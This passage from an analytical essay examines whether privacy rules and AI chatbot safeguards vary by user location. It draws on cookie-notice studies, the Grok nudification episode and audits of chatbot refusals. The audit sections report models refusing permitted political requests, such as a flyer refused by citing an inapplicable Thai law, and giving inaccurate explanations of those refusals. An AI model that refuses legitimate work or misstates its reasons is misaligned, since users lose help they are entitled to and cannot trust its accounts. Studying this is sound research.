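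Open double standards can also embarrass a company. Siegmann and Anderljung mention the criticism of Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. They think AI companies might be especially exposed to such criticism, because journalists watch them closely and their employees have protested company decisions. The risk would come mainly from differences that people can see and care about, such as weaker protection for children outside Europe.

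Almada and Radu (2024) also expect the Act to spread. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, they argue that it tries to protect fundamental rights with product-safety methods that are poorly suited to the task. Other countries that copied the Act could end up with the same weaknesses.

### Where the two views part

The two sides share most of the theory, so their remaining disagreements are largely about facts:

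- How much does it cost to separate an AI product? Neither Engler nor Anderljung had figures for keeping two versions of a large model. The answer depends on how often a provider can satisfy a regulator with a filter or a setting, and how often it has to retrain.
- Do people outside the region want the safety measure? A hospital in Toronto may pay more for a model with thorough safety documentation, while a novelist in Chicago may switch to a rival after a few unnecessary refusals. Demand could therefore spread some parts of a law and confine others.
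- Would firms rather leave? Meyers argues in Competition Policy International that online services have more reason to stay than manufacturers do. A manufacturer can ship its goods to another market, but an online service that leaves Europe just loses the revenue. Europe provided 22% of Meta's revenue and 24% of Apple's, according to their annual reports at the time. Even so, Meyers saw a growing number of delayed or missing products, including Apple's AI features. The argument is also weaker for AI than for social media, because every answer from a chatbot uses computing power. A provider that is short of computing power can use what it saves in Europe to serve customers elsewhere.

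## What studies of cookie notices and privacy policies found

Cookie notices are a good test of the two forecasts because companies can easily show them in only one region. Privacy policies take longer to compare, but they state the rights a company promises people in different places, and those rights probably matter more to users than the notice does.

### National websites treated all visitors alike

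*The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices*, by van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues, tested 1,543 websites from 18 countries in January 2019, about seven months after the GDPR took effect. Fifteen of the countries were in the EU, which then included the UK, and the others were Canada, Switzerland and the US. In the paper's example, a Belgian reads nu.nl, a Dutch news site with servers in Ireland and a Finnish owner, so any of four countries' rules might apply. The researchers guessed that a site would follow the rules of its main audience's country, and that its domain, such as .nl or .fr, would indicate which country that was.

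For each of the 18 countries, the researchers took the top 100 sites under its domain, using .com for the US. Their software loaded every site through a VPN from all 18 countries, with the browser set to the local language. It searched each page for any of about 9,000 elements that a browser extension uses to recognise cookie notices. When the researchers checked a sample by eye, they found that the software had almost never reported a notice that wasn't there but had missed about 18% of the real ones. Most of the missed notices were on Dutch sites and were "cookie walls", which cover the whole screen until the visitor clicks.

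The software found notices on 40.2% of the sites, averaged over all the vantage points. About 67% of .fr sites had a notice, compared with 39% of .de sites, 21% of .pt sites and 18% of .ca sites. A typical Dutch notice had 101 words and a typical German one had 27, a difference that may reflect the guidance of each country's regulator.

The visitor's location made almost no difference to these national sites. The study compared statistical models using a score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, where lower is better. A model that used only the site's domain scored 31,874, and one that used only the visitor's country scored 34,242. Adding the visitor's country to the first model made it slightly worse, at 31,890. Canadian and Parisian visitors therefore usually saw the same thing, whether they opened a French newspaper's site or a Canadian university's. The popular belief that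 only people in the EU get cookie notices is wrong for sites like these.

This is weaker evidence for the Brussels Effect than it appears. As Frankenreiter explains, the GDPR covers a company based in the EU wherever its customers are, so a French newspaper may ask an American for consent because the law requires it.

Canadian and Swiss sites are a better test because most of them have no such duty. They also treated all visitors alike, but about four in five showed no notice to anyone. These sites mostly gave Europeans the Canadian or Swiss version rather than giving everyone the European one. That can be lawful, since the GDPR generally applies to a foreign business only if it targets people in the EU. Some Canadian sites, including the University of Calgary's, did show notices to Canadians. Van Eijk and colleagues suggest that some provinces may have stricter rules, or that some organisations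 found it simpler to apply the GDPR to everyone. The second explanation would be a small de facto Brussels Effect.

### The .com sites were different

Visitors to .com sites were more likely to see a notice if they were in the EU. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much more likely, so the difference is worth recomputing from the model's coefficients.

The model estimates the odds that a notice appears, which are the chance that it appears divided by the chance that it doesn't. The baseline is a visit to a Belgian (.be) site from outside the EU. The coefficients, in log odds, are −1.21 for a .com site, 0.07 for a visit from the EU, and an additional 0.75 when both apply.

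- For a .com site and a visitor outside the EU, the total is −1.21, which puts the odds 70% below the baseline. The paper's text agrees.
- For a .com site and a visitor in the EU, it is −1.21 + 0.07 + 0.75 = −0.39, which puts the odds 32% *below* the baseline. The text says 32% above, apparently because of a slip with the sign.
- Moving the visitor from outside the EU to inside adds 0.07 + 0.75 = 0.82, so the odds on a .com site rise by 127%. The paper's table has 112%, which counts only the 0.75. Its discussion has 102%, possibly from adding 70 and 32.

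We can convert these odds into probabilities using the model's intercept, −0.85. A .com site had about a 22% chance of showing a notice to a visitor inside the EU and about an 11% chance of showing one to a visitor outside it. If these estimates are right, roughly half the .com sites that showed a notice to EU visitors did not show it to visitors elsewhere.

That estimate is rough. The sample started with only 100 .com sites, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.75 runs from 0.35 to 1.15. Redirects also explain part of the gap. Google.com, for example, sent visitors to local versions such as google.nl, so the software sometimes compared two different sites.

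### Popular global sites show far more notices to Europeans

Later studies started from global rankings of popular websites, so they included many more sites with an international audience. In early 2022, for *Exploring the Cookieverse*, Rasaii, Singh and colleagues visited the top 10,000 sites from Germany, Sweden, Brazil, India, South Africa, Australia and both coasts of the US. Their software looked for words such as "cookies" and "consent" in 12 languages. When they checked the top 1,000 sites by hand, they found that it had detected 513 of the 518 notices. Across all 10,000 sites, it detected notices on about 47% when visiting from the EU and on less than 30% when visiting from elsewhere.

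The gap was wider in *RegTrack*, a February 2026 workshop paper that Prasad, Vora and colleagues describe as work in progress. They combined the top 1,000 sites worldwide with the top 100 in each of six countries, then removed sites that failed to load properly from any of their eight vantage points, which left 743. They found notices on 60–61% of these sites when they visited from France, Germany and Ireland, but on 35% from Quebec, 28% from California and Singapore, 25% from India and 24% from Ohio.

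Prasad and colleagues also counted the advertising and tracking domains that each page contacted, meaning the web addresses of companies that serve adverts or follow people between sites. On sites with a notice, the averages were:

| Visitor's location | Before accepting cookies | After accepting cookies |
|---|---|---|
| France | 9.3 | 33.9 |
| Ohio | 48.5 | 56.2 |

On these averages, someone in Ohio who has agreed to nothing encounters more trackers than someone in France who has accepted everything. The two rows cover different sets of sites, since far fewer sites show a notice in Ohio, and regional advertising markets may explain some of the gap. But Rasaii and colleagues saw the same pattern on individual sites. On the New York Times site, visitors from Germany or Sweden received about 5 third-party cookies (cookies set by a company other than the website itself), visitors from Brazil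 received 10, and visitors from the other countries received more than 80. So both the amount of tracking and what the site told people about it varied by region.

Neither study provides much evidence about withholding, because both excluded sites that didn't load from every vantage point. Prasad and colleagues mention geographic blocking as one reason 26% of their original list dropped out. An American newspaper that blocks Europeans would be missing from these figures, although it has responded to the law more drastically than any site that remains.

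### Californian links spread further than European notices

California's privacy law requires many businesses that sell personal data to put a link on their homepage with words like "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". Rasaii and colleagues looked for this link on 300 sites, drawn from the top, middle and bottom of their list. They found it on 39 sites when visiting from California, 29 from the eastern US and 21 from Germany.

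Eleven sites showed the link to visitors in California but not to visitors in the eastern US. The other 28 showed it in both places, and many of them also showed it in Germany.

One likely reason the Californian link spread further than the European notice is that extending it to other users costs a company much less per person. The link is often a line of small print at the bottom of the page, and few visitors are likely to click on it, whereas a cookie notice interrupts everyone and each refusal can reduce the site's advertising income. The Californian law also protects the state's residents while they are travelling, so a company that hides the link in New York may hide it from some people who are entitled to see it.

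The sample had only 39 sites, so the exact proportions could easily differ in a larger one. Still, the comparison suggests that how far a rule spreads depends partly on how much a firm loses by complying, even when a second version is cheap to build.

### How many sites drop the notice outside the EU?

The share of sites showing a notice in the EU that drop it elsewhere is a more useful measure of how many sites change their behaviour than the headline percentages, which measure this only indirectly. Some sites show no notice anywhere, perhaps because they set no cookies that require consent.

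Let E be the share of sites with a notice when the visitor is in the EU, and O the share when the visitor is in another place. If every site that shows a notice in the other place also shows one in the EU, then the share that drops it is

(E − O) / E

For the 2022 crawl, E is 47% and O is at most 30%, so the answer is at least 17/47, or about 36%. For Ohio in 2026, it is 36/60, or about 60%. The same calculation gives these figures for other comparisons:

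| Study and comparison | From the EU | From elsewhere | Implied share that drops the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Eijk and colleagues, .com sites, 2019 (from their model) | 22% | 11% | about 50% |
| Rasaii and colleagues, top 10,000 sites, 2022 | 47% | under 30% | at least 36% |
| Rasaii and colleagues, 300 sites, Germany and eastern US, 2022 | 51% | 22% | about 57% |
| Rasaii and colleagues, 300 sites, Germany and Brazil, 2022 | 51% | 30% | about 41% |
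| Prasad and colleagues, EU and Ohio, 2026 | 60–61% | 24% | about 60% |
| Prasad and colleagues, EU and California, 2026 | 60–61% | 28% | about 54% |
| Prasad and colleagues, EU and Quebec, 2026 | 60–61% | 35% | about 42% |

The assumption behind the formula is probably not exactly true, since a site might show a notice in California because of Californian law and show none in Germany. If some sites do this, the formula understates the share that drops the notice, because fewer of the notices in California belong to sites that also show one in the EU. For example, if 3% of all sites showed a notice in Ohio but not in the EU, the share that drops it in Ohio would be 39/60, or 65%, instead of 60%.

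The 2022 data also allow a rough check that doesn't need the assumption. From Germany, the software could find a notice and click "accept" on about 40% of sites, and it could do so from all eight vantage points on 18% of sites. So somewhat under half of the notices it could accept from Germany appeared, in a form it could handle, at all eight.

The figures of 36% in 2022 and 60% in 2026 don't show that websites are separating their visitors more, because they were measured differently. The 2022 figure comes from 10,000 sites and compares the EU with several other places, while the 2026 figure comes from 743 mostly more popular sites and compares the EU only with Ohio. The two teams also used different software to find notices. In a 300-site sample from 2022, the figure for the eastern US was already 57%, almost the same as the 2026 figure for Ohio.

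The differences between places are easier to interpret, because each study visited the same sites from all of them. Fewer sites dropped the notice in Quebec than in Ohio. Canadian law generally requires some form of consent for collecting personal data, though the consent can be implied, and Ohio's rules are more permissive. Results in Brazil, whose data protection law resembles the GDPR, were closer to the EU's than results in the eastern US were. So local law probably explains some of the notices outside the EU, and those notices shouldn't count towards a de facto Brussels Effect.

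### Consent software makes separation routine

Many websites buy their cookie notices from companies such as OneTrust and Cookiebot instead of building them. In *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, Tang, Bui and Shin (2025) studied 1,793 popular sites with cookie notices from eight English-speaking places: Ireland, the UK, California, Michigan, Canada, South Africa, Singapore and Australia. They report that consent software often looks up the visitor's location and picks a notice to suit that region's law. A visitor in Ireland may get a detailed menu of choices, while a visitor in Michigan gets a short statement or nothing.

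This moves part of the decision from the website to the software vendor. The vendor works out what each country's law seems to require, and its customers can adopt that interpretation by keeping the default setting. Tang and colleagues think vendors and website developers often get the law wrong. A website's owner may therefore treat Europeans and Americans differently without having compared the costs.

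The same sites set almost 12 more cookies on average in the US than in the EU. They set 6 to 8 more than in the EU in Canada, Singapore, South Africa and Australia, which have their own privacy laws. But even in the EU, 96% of the sites violated the visitor's choices at least once, compared with 98% in the US. For example, some set cookies that the visitor had rejected or that the cookie menu didn't list.

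Consent software can't explain all the regional differences. Rasaii and colleagues detected it on only about 13% of the top 1,000 sites when they visited from Germany, and on none of the top 46. The largest internet companies seem to prefer to handle consent themselves.

In *Cross-Jurisdictional Compliance with Privacy Laws*, Smeets, Campobasso and Zannone studied what choices notices give people, not only whether a notice appears. They simulated visits from the EU, the UK, California and Canada to 535 news, shopping and government websites from the EU, the UK, the US and Canada. Websites tended to adapt their privacy options to the visitor's location instead of applying the strictest law to everyone. They also complied better with local law than with foreign laws that applied to them.

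The sites that adapted to users' locations broke EU and UK rules more often than the others, though they complied better with California's. Smeets and colleagues also found that California's law, which sets precise requirements for the interface, produced more uniform designs than the GDPR, which leaves the design open. A company can copy a required sentence into a regional template without much thought, but it has to make more decisions of its own to satisfy a rule that consent must be "freely given".

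### Most companies that added privacy rights kept them for Europeans

The GDPR also gave people rights that can cost a company more than a notice does, such as the right to have their data deleted or to take a copy to a competitor. To see who got these rights, Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019, collecting up to one version a week from each. Of these, 357 were popular US sites run by companies outside the EU. The other 336 were German and British sites, included mainly for comparison.

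The US policies changed more around May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, than at any other time in those two years. Their average length grew by 17% between April and July, from 3,405 to 3,973 words, but the European policies grew by about 60%. More than a third of the US sites added nothing, and only 18% rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook did.

Sixty-seven of the US sites had a European version whose policy was also in the sample, so Frankenreiter could compare what the same company told each audience. About half of these sites (33) added noticeably more new text to the European policy than to the American one.

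Companies used several methods to separate their users:

- Amazon had essentially the same policy for American, British and German customers until 22 May 2018, when it changed the European ones and left the American one alone.
- WhatsApp published a new policy on its German site that explained users' GDPR rights at length. Its US policy stayed as it was from August 2016 to January 2020, although WhatsApp belonged to Facebook, which had promised its new protections to everyone.
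- Pinterest gave everyone the same text, but the text reserved certain rights for users in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

Pinterest's method shows why counting new words can mislead, since an American policy can add a lot of European legal language without giving Americans any new protections. Frankenreiter therefore also used a sample of 246 sites for which people had read and scored the April and October 2018 versions of the policy by hand. The score was the number of GDPR requirements the policy met, out of nine. Seven of these were rights that users could exercise against the company, and two concerned the legal basis for collecting data.

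| Policies in October 2018 | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| European sites, for EU users | 6.13 |
| US sites, for EU users | 2.98 |
| US sites, for US users | 1.23 |

Of the 150 US sites in this sample, 52 promised more than half of the nine items to EU users, but only 10 did so for US users.

In the hand-read sample, 58 of the 150 US sites (39%) gave better terms to Europeans. Many of the others treated both groups alike because they hadn't improved anyone's rights. Between April and October, 70 sites strengthened their protections for somebody, and most of those took steps to limit the benefits to Europeans. Frankenreiter's summary that most US online services treat the two groups differently is accurate only for those 70 sites.

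### The largest companies were more likely to include everyone

Google and Facebook, the best-known exceptions, gave American and European users essentially the same revised privacy policy. Four of the five biggest online services chose to apply the GDPR's protections worldwide, at least on paper. Because a few companies account for a large share of what people do online, worldwide extension looks rarer when measured by number of websites than by number of users.

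Among the 70 sites that strengthened protections, larger ones were more likely to extend them to Americans. In Frankenreiter's model, a shopping site with a tenth of its visitors in the EU had a 24% chance of treating everyone alike if it had about 22 million visitors a month, and a 40% chance if it had about 113 million.

The type of business mattered even more. The predicted chance for a dating site of the smaller size was 81%, but the model was based on only 70 sites of all kinds, so the exact figure is unreliable. As the previous section explained, both patterns point to demand more than to the cost of separation.

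Companies could also withdraw privacy rights they had granted. In April 2018, Airbnb's US policy let any user ask it to erase their personal information. In January 2019, the company limited this right to people "in certain jurisdictions". Facebook kept its worldwide policy but limited who could enforce it. Before the GDPR took effect, it moved users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from contracts with its European subsidiary to contracts with an American company. Some commentators thought the main purpose was to avoid European enforcement over its treatment of those users.

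A company may do more or less than its privacy policy promises. The privacy professionals whom Frankenreiter interviewed dismissed the idea that companies quietly gave everyone the rights that their policies reserved for Europeans. But policies don't always reflect changes to how a website works. Frankenreiter cites research by Christian Peukert and colleagues, who found that websites reduced their use of other companies' services after the GDPR, even in situations that the law didn't cover. That may be the best evidence in this field for a Brussels Effect driven by cost. When engineers remove an outside service from a site's code, it disappears for every visitor unless they build a way to keep it for some.

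### National and worldwide audiences

Smeets and colleagues point out that earlier studies disagreed about how much the visitor's location matters. Results from 2019 suggested that it mattered very little, while those from 2022 and 2026 showed a large effect. Differences in whom the websites serve explain much of the disagreement.

In the 2019 study, 17 of the 18 lists of sites came from national domains. A Portuguese newspaper would gain very little by hiding its cookie notice from its few readers in Ohio, and EU law may require it to treat them like its other readers. A Canadian university has little reason to build a notice for the few visitors it gets from Portugal. Both can follow one rule for everyone, usually their home country's.

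A site with a worldwide audience has millions of users both inside and outside the EU. Asking all of them for consent could cost it a lot of advertising income, while showing the notice only in Europe costs little. In the earlier inequality, N × k is large and F is small, so we should expect these sites to treat visitors differently by location. About half or more of those that show Europeans a notice seem to drop it for Americans.

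The 2026 data provide some further support. Of the 118 sites that Prasad and colleagues identified as having servers in the US, about 63% showed a notice to visitors from the EU and 27% to visitors from Ohio. This implies that about 57% of the sites that showed the notice to EU visitors dropped it for Ohio visitors. For 55 sites with servers in the EU, the figures were about 61% and 42%, which implies that only about 31% dropped it. The difference is in the expected direction, although server location is a crude guide to a site's audience.

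A website's audience doesn't fully explain whether it treats visitors differently by location. Smeets and colleagues found that websites adapted to the visitor's location, even though many of the news and government sites they studied presumably serve one country. Frankenreiter found no clear relationship between a site's share of European visitors and its decision to extend privacy rights to Americans. None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to sort websites by where their visitors live and then measure their notices.

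Large AI providers serve many countries with one product, so they are more comparable to the sites with worldwide audiences. The cookie notices on those sites suggest that a provider will often apply a rule only in Europe if it can do so with a setting and would lose money by applying it elsewhere. The privacy policies complicate this prediction, because the largest companies were the most willing to extend their terms to everyone, and two of them, Google and Facebook's owner Meta, are now AI providers.

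## Do chatbots refuse or permit different things in different places?

The clearest documented case of an AI provider varying a safeguard by region is from January 2026, when the social network X announced two restrictions on its chatbot Grok on the same day. One applied to all users, and the other applied only to users in countries where the images it restricted are illegal.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built its chatbot Grok into his social network X and also offers it through a separate website and app. In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress strangers in photographs, with requests such as "remove her clothes". The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period, according to Matthews (2026) in The Washington Times.

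### One safeguard for everyone, another for some countries

X's safety team published its statement on 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the wording, and *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) describes what the Associated Press found when it tried the tool the next morning.

| What X said | Where it applied | What reporters found on 15 January |
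|---|---|---|
| The Grok account no longer edits photos to put real people in revealing clothing | Everywhere, including for paying users | Free users of X could still edit images with the "Edit image" button |
| Grok on X no longer generates images of real people in bikinis, underwear and the like | Only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" | A free account in California could generate images of people in bikinis |
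| Nothing about the separate Grok website and app | – | The editing tool still worked there |

X also limited image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, so that it could identify people who misused the tool.

Editing and generating images put different people at risk. Editing starts from a photograph, so it can target a classmate or a colleague. Generating an image from a written description mostly works for people who appear often in the model's training data, such as celebrities. That may be why X restricted editing for everyone but restricted generating only where it had to.

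The split also fits the earlier inequality, in which a firm extends a rule when N × k is less than F. After weeks of public outrage, a worldwide ban on undressing strangers probably did X little harm, or even helped it. A worldwide ban on bikini pictures of celebrities would have taken away something some users wanted and that is legal in many places. F was small because X has hidden individual posts for years in countries whose governments demanded it.

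X's regional promise is hard to check because it depends on where X thinks such images are illegal. The bikini images from California, for example, could mean that the block failed or that X thought such images were legal there.

### The larger gap was between two versions of Grok

AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, had been sampling the images that the Grok account posted on X. Its report *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) found that about half of those posted between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. Most of that fall came before X published its statement late on the 14th, so the new geofence can't explain it.

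The separate Grok website and app were far more permissive than Grok on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people could use them to make images with full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors, and it reported these images to French regulators.

WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* describes a small test in two countries. Reporters used free accounts on the Grok website in the UK and the US, and in both places Grok removed the clothing from pictures of men without any apparent restriction. Two images are very little evidence, but they suggest that in mid-January a user's choice of website mattered more than the user's country.

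The problem continued well after January. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a later WIRED investigation that found explicit fake images of celebrities and a politician among Grok's public creations.

### Regulators asked mainly about their own residents

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on the 11th. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on the 12th, and California's attorney general did so on the 14th. The European Commission said it would check that X's changes "effectively protect citizens in the EU". A provider could pass that test with a geofence, since the test covers only citizens in the EU.

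Some of these inquiries have gone on for most of the year. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation in October. The Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act had produced no outcome by 3 December, when the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle wrote *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). She points out that X has filed three annual risk reports under that law, none of which mentions Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

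Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, and that X should have assessed it either way. The Act's heaviest duties apply to X because it is a very large platform. xAI therefore had a stronger legal reason to restrict Grok inside X than on the website, which may help explain why the website was more permissive.

The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images also covers separate services. Its early effect looks modest, as nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. A site that ignores the rule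 inside the EU can't be expected to apply it to users elsewhere.

### Age checks, election questions and therapy apps

Other providers have also changed what their chatbots do for some users. The protections for teenagers have mostly applied worldwide, although some reached different regions at different times.

- OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software estimates from an account's details and activity whether the user is under 18, and if so it limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI intended it for all regions but said that the EU would get it some weeks later, because of regional requirements.
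- Meta announced in the same month that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until it had a new version ready. It had earlier announced parental controls for those characters, to start in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia.
- Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s across its platform. Much of the pressure had come from American lawsuits and politicians.

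ChatGPT's safeguard for children that guesses users' ages from their behaviour reached Europe later than the United States. The delay was apparently due to EU law, which closely regulates the processing of personal data that such software requires. A strict region can therefore get a protection later than a lax one, and someone who compared ChatGPT in Paris and Chicago during launch week might have wrongly concluded that the US government cared more about children.

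No European rule prompted the changes at Meta and Character.AI, though they look like a regional rule extended worldwide. Both companies are American and were under pressure at home. Weaker protection for children abroad would also have been an embarrassing double standard.

Before the many elections of 2024, Google restricted which election questions its chatbot Gemini would answer, and it named the US and India among the countries affected. No single law required this, so Google was using a regional setting to apply its own policy.

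The narrowest regional blocks cover single American states. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, except where a licensed professional uses AI for limited support tasks. The company behind Ash called its app therapy, so it had a clear reason to leave. It blocked people in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people also use for emotional support, had no such clear reason and stayed available there.

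### Most audits changed the prompt and left the location alone

Company announcements describe only the differences a company chooses to mention. To find others, researchers send chatbots large numbers of prompts and compare the answers. Several of these audits have produced headlines about chatbots treating countries differently, but most varied the language of the prompt or the country it named rather than the user's location.

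In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven American and Chinese models about public rules without saying which country they meant. They gave each model 60 prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Chinese, under three sets of background instructions, for a total of 2,520 responses. A bilingual reader then recorded which country's rules each response assumed.

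When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts described American rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts described China's. With no added instructions, the models hedged more, but the pattern was the same. The American models' answers assumed Chinese rules for 42.9% of Chinese prompts and 0.4% of English prompts, and all seven models showed the same tendency.

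So a Chinese student in Toronto who asks in Chinese about tax may get an answer about tax in China. This is a practical problem, but it isn't geofencing. Refusals were also rare in this study, so it provides little evidence about safeguards.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) studied refusals in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They asked 14 models about political figures, using the six official languages of the United Nations. They too varied the language but sent every query from one place.

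Two other audits varied the country the prompt was about. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. For the other half, a model took questions that are sensitive in China and wrote equivalents for other countries, including the US, France and Israel.

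Refusal rates differed greatly among their seven models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, completely refused 63% of the prompts, GPT-4o refused 37%, and OLMo 7B, the most compliant, refused about 19%. Many of these refusals depended on wording. When the researchers reworded each prompt to ask just whether the model could discuss the topic, GPT-4o refused only 7%.

Yadav and colleagues found that models complied most often with prompts about the US and France and refused most often when the prompt concerned China or Russia. These differences don't fully fit their conclusion that refusals "do not differ across countries", though a model that refused a lot for one country also tended to refuse a lot for the others.

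The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) found a larger gap. The Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it.

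The Board sent all its queries from an internet address in Australia, mostly to servers in the US. In one query, it asked Gemini 3 Pro for a protest flyer against the King of Thailand. The model declined, citing the Thai law against insulting the monarchy, although no Thai law governed the request.

If Thai law is the real cause, it has affected users it doesn't cover, much as Bradford expected European rules to do, but probably without any company deciding to extend it. The model may have learned from its training data that such criticism is dangerous. The Oversight Board says it can't tell whether the training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions produced the gap, and it warns that models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable. For example, some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when the prompt concerned Xi Jinping, but then wrote the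 flyer about Donald Trump.

The audit doesn't show whether Gemini behaves differently for someone in Bangkok, though. Gemini might refuse the same request there at the same rate, or Google might add a stricter filter for Thai users.

### One large audit did change the location

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, sent 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages to 15 models, using VPNs in 12 countries, including the US, Germany, Iran and South Africa. They collected more than 700,000 responses. They tested seven models only as online services, seven only on their own machines, and DeepSeek V3 both ways. Only the online services could respond to the user's apparent location.

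The researchers counted both hard moderation, meaning outright refusals, and soft moderation, which covers evasive answers, long disclaimers, ethical objections and misinformation. Soft moderation is a very broad category. When a user wrote that gay people were a burden on society, the researchers counted Gemini's reply that it strongly disagreed as soft moderation. Their moderation rates are therefore much higher than what most people would consider a refusal rate.

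The study's summary reports that the models softly moderated 14.3% of responses in "German contexts" and 24.9% in "Zulu contexts". These are averages for each language across all locations, so they don't mean that people in South Africa get more evasive answers than people in Germany.

The overall moderation rates show how much each factor mattered:

| What differed | Lower figure | Higher figure |
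|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.1, 20.6% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 38.4% |
| Language of the prompt | Portuguese, 22.4% | Zulu, 33.8% |
| Location of the VPN | Average of all locations, 29.8% | Russia, the highest, 33.0% |

Moderation in Russia was only about three points above the average, and that gap may come entirely from which models were available there. Only three of the eight online models accepted requests from Russia. One was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated the most of all the models. None were from OpenAI, which had the model that moderated the least.

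Countries can have different average moderation rates even when each model behaves the same everywhere. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku moderates 38.4% of responses in every country and GPT-4.1 moderates 20.6%. A country with both models has an average of 29.5%, and a country with only Claude has an average of 38.4%. The averages differ because different services are available, which is a form of withholding.

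A better comparison keeps the model and the topic the same. In the paper's most striking example, Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of its responses to statements about German politics when the requests came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany, and about 29% when they came from Brazil.

These gaps are large, and the paper reports that the one between India and Brazil is statistically significant, but there are good reasons to treat them with caution.

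- The sample is smaller than 700,000 responses suggests. For each topic and country, the researchers used at most 20 statements in about 12 languages, or roughly 240 responses per model and location. Twelve translations of one statement are not twelve independent tests.
- They ran each query once. Chatbots vary their answers at random, so some of the difference between two places would also appear between two runs from the same place.
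- They had many chances to find a gap. The design has 44 combinations of topic and country, and with eight online models that makes about 350 places to look, before anyone compares pairs of locations. Some of the largest gaps will be accidents.

The law also doesn't easily explain the pattern. A provider worried about German speech rules would restrict discussion of German politics in Germany, and would have little reason to restrict it more in India.

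Another result is closer to what a regional rule might produce. The models moderated political content 38% more often for requests from Germany than for the average location, and 34% more often for requests from Brazil. These are relative increases. The models moderated political content only about 17% of the time overall, so the German rate was perhaps 23% or 24%. Germany was the only EU country in the study, so we can't tell whether France or Spain would show the same pattern. The average also includes places where most of the models were unavailable, so it has the same problem as the Russian figure.

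The audit provides more evidence about the product layer, because it compared DeepSeek V3 with and without DeepSeek's own service around it. The online version softly moderated 26.8% of responses, against 23.2% for the version run on the researchers' machines. (The paper's summary reverses this result.) For statements about religion in China, the online version moderated 41%, against about 24% for the downloaded model. The weights were meant to be the same, so the service probably caused much of the difference. A provider that can add moderation this way could also add it by region, though this comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek does.

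Lipphardt and colleagues also told Qwen 2.5, a downloaded model, where the user was, and found no significant change in how much it moderated. This is some evidence against models learning to treat countries differently, but the test covered only one model.

### What nobody has measured yet

If a provider determines location from the account's country or the payment card instead of the IP address, it will treat a researcher who uses one account through 12 VPNs as the same customer every time. Finding no difference would then be weak evidence of what residents of those countries get.

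The researchers also sent their requests through programming interfaces, which software developers use, whereas most people use an app or a website. Moderation can differ between the two. In a later study of 100 sensitive statements, summarised by the research site Lantern, one automated judge classified 18% of responses from the web versions of Gemini and ChatGPT as moderated. Through the programming interfaces, the figures were 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. The audit may therefore have missed some of the filters that a provider could most easily change by region.

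No one appears to have done a large audit of what chatbots refuse by users' true location, using local accounts and the ordinary apps. So far, the evidence that refusals differ by place comes mainly from company announcements, and the best attempt to measure the differences found that they were small, unexplained or both.

The models in that attempt are also old, dating from 2024 and early 2025. That is well before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. None of these location tests can show whether such rerouting depends on the user's country.

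## When providers delay or withhold a product in a region

A company can avoid a regional rule by keeping its product out of the region. The cookie studies provide little evidence about companies that do this, and Bradford and Engler wrote mostly about what companies do if they stay.

The best-known web precedent is American newspapers. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, European visitors to the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune got a message that the site was "currently unavailable in most European countries" (Fortune, *Blocking 500 Million Users Is Easier Than Complying With GDPR*, 2018). The papers had had two years to prepare. That August, about a third of the 100 largest US newspapers were still blocking Europe (South, *More than 1,000 U.S. News Sites Are Still Unavailable in Europe*, 2018). They blocked readers by location, so they also shut out American tourists and expatriates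 there (Reints, *These Major U.S. News Sites Are Blocked in the EU*, 2018).

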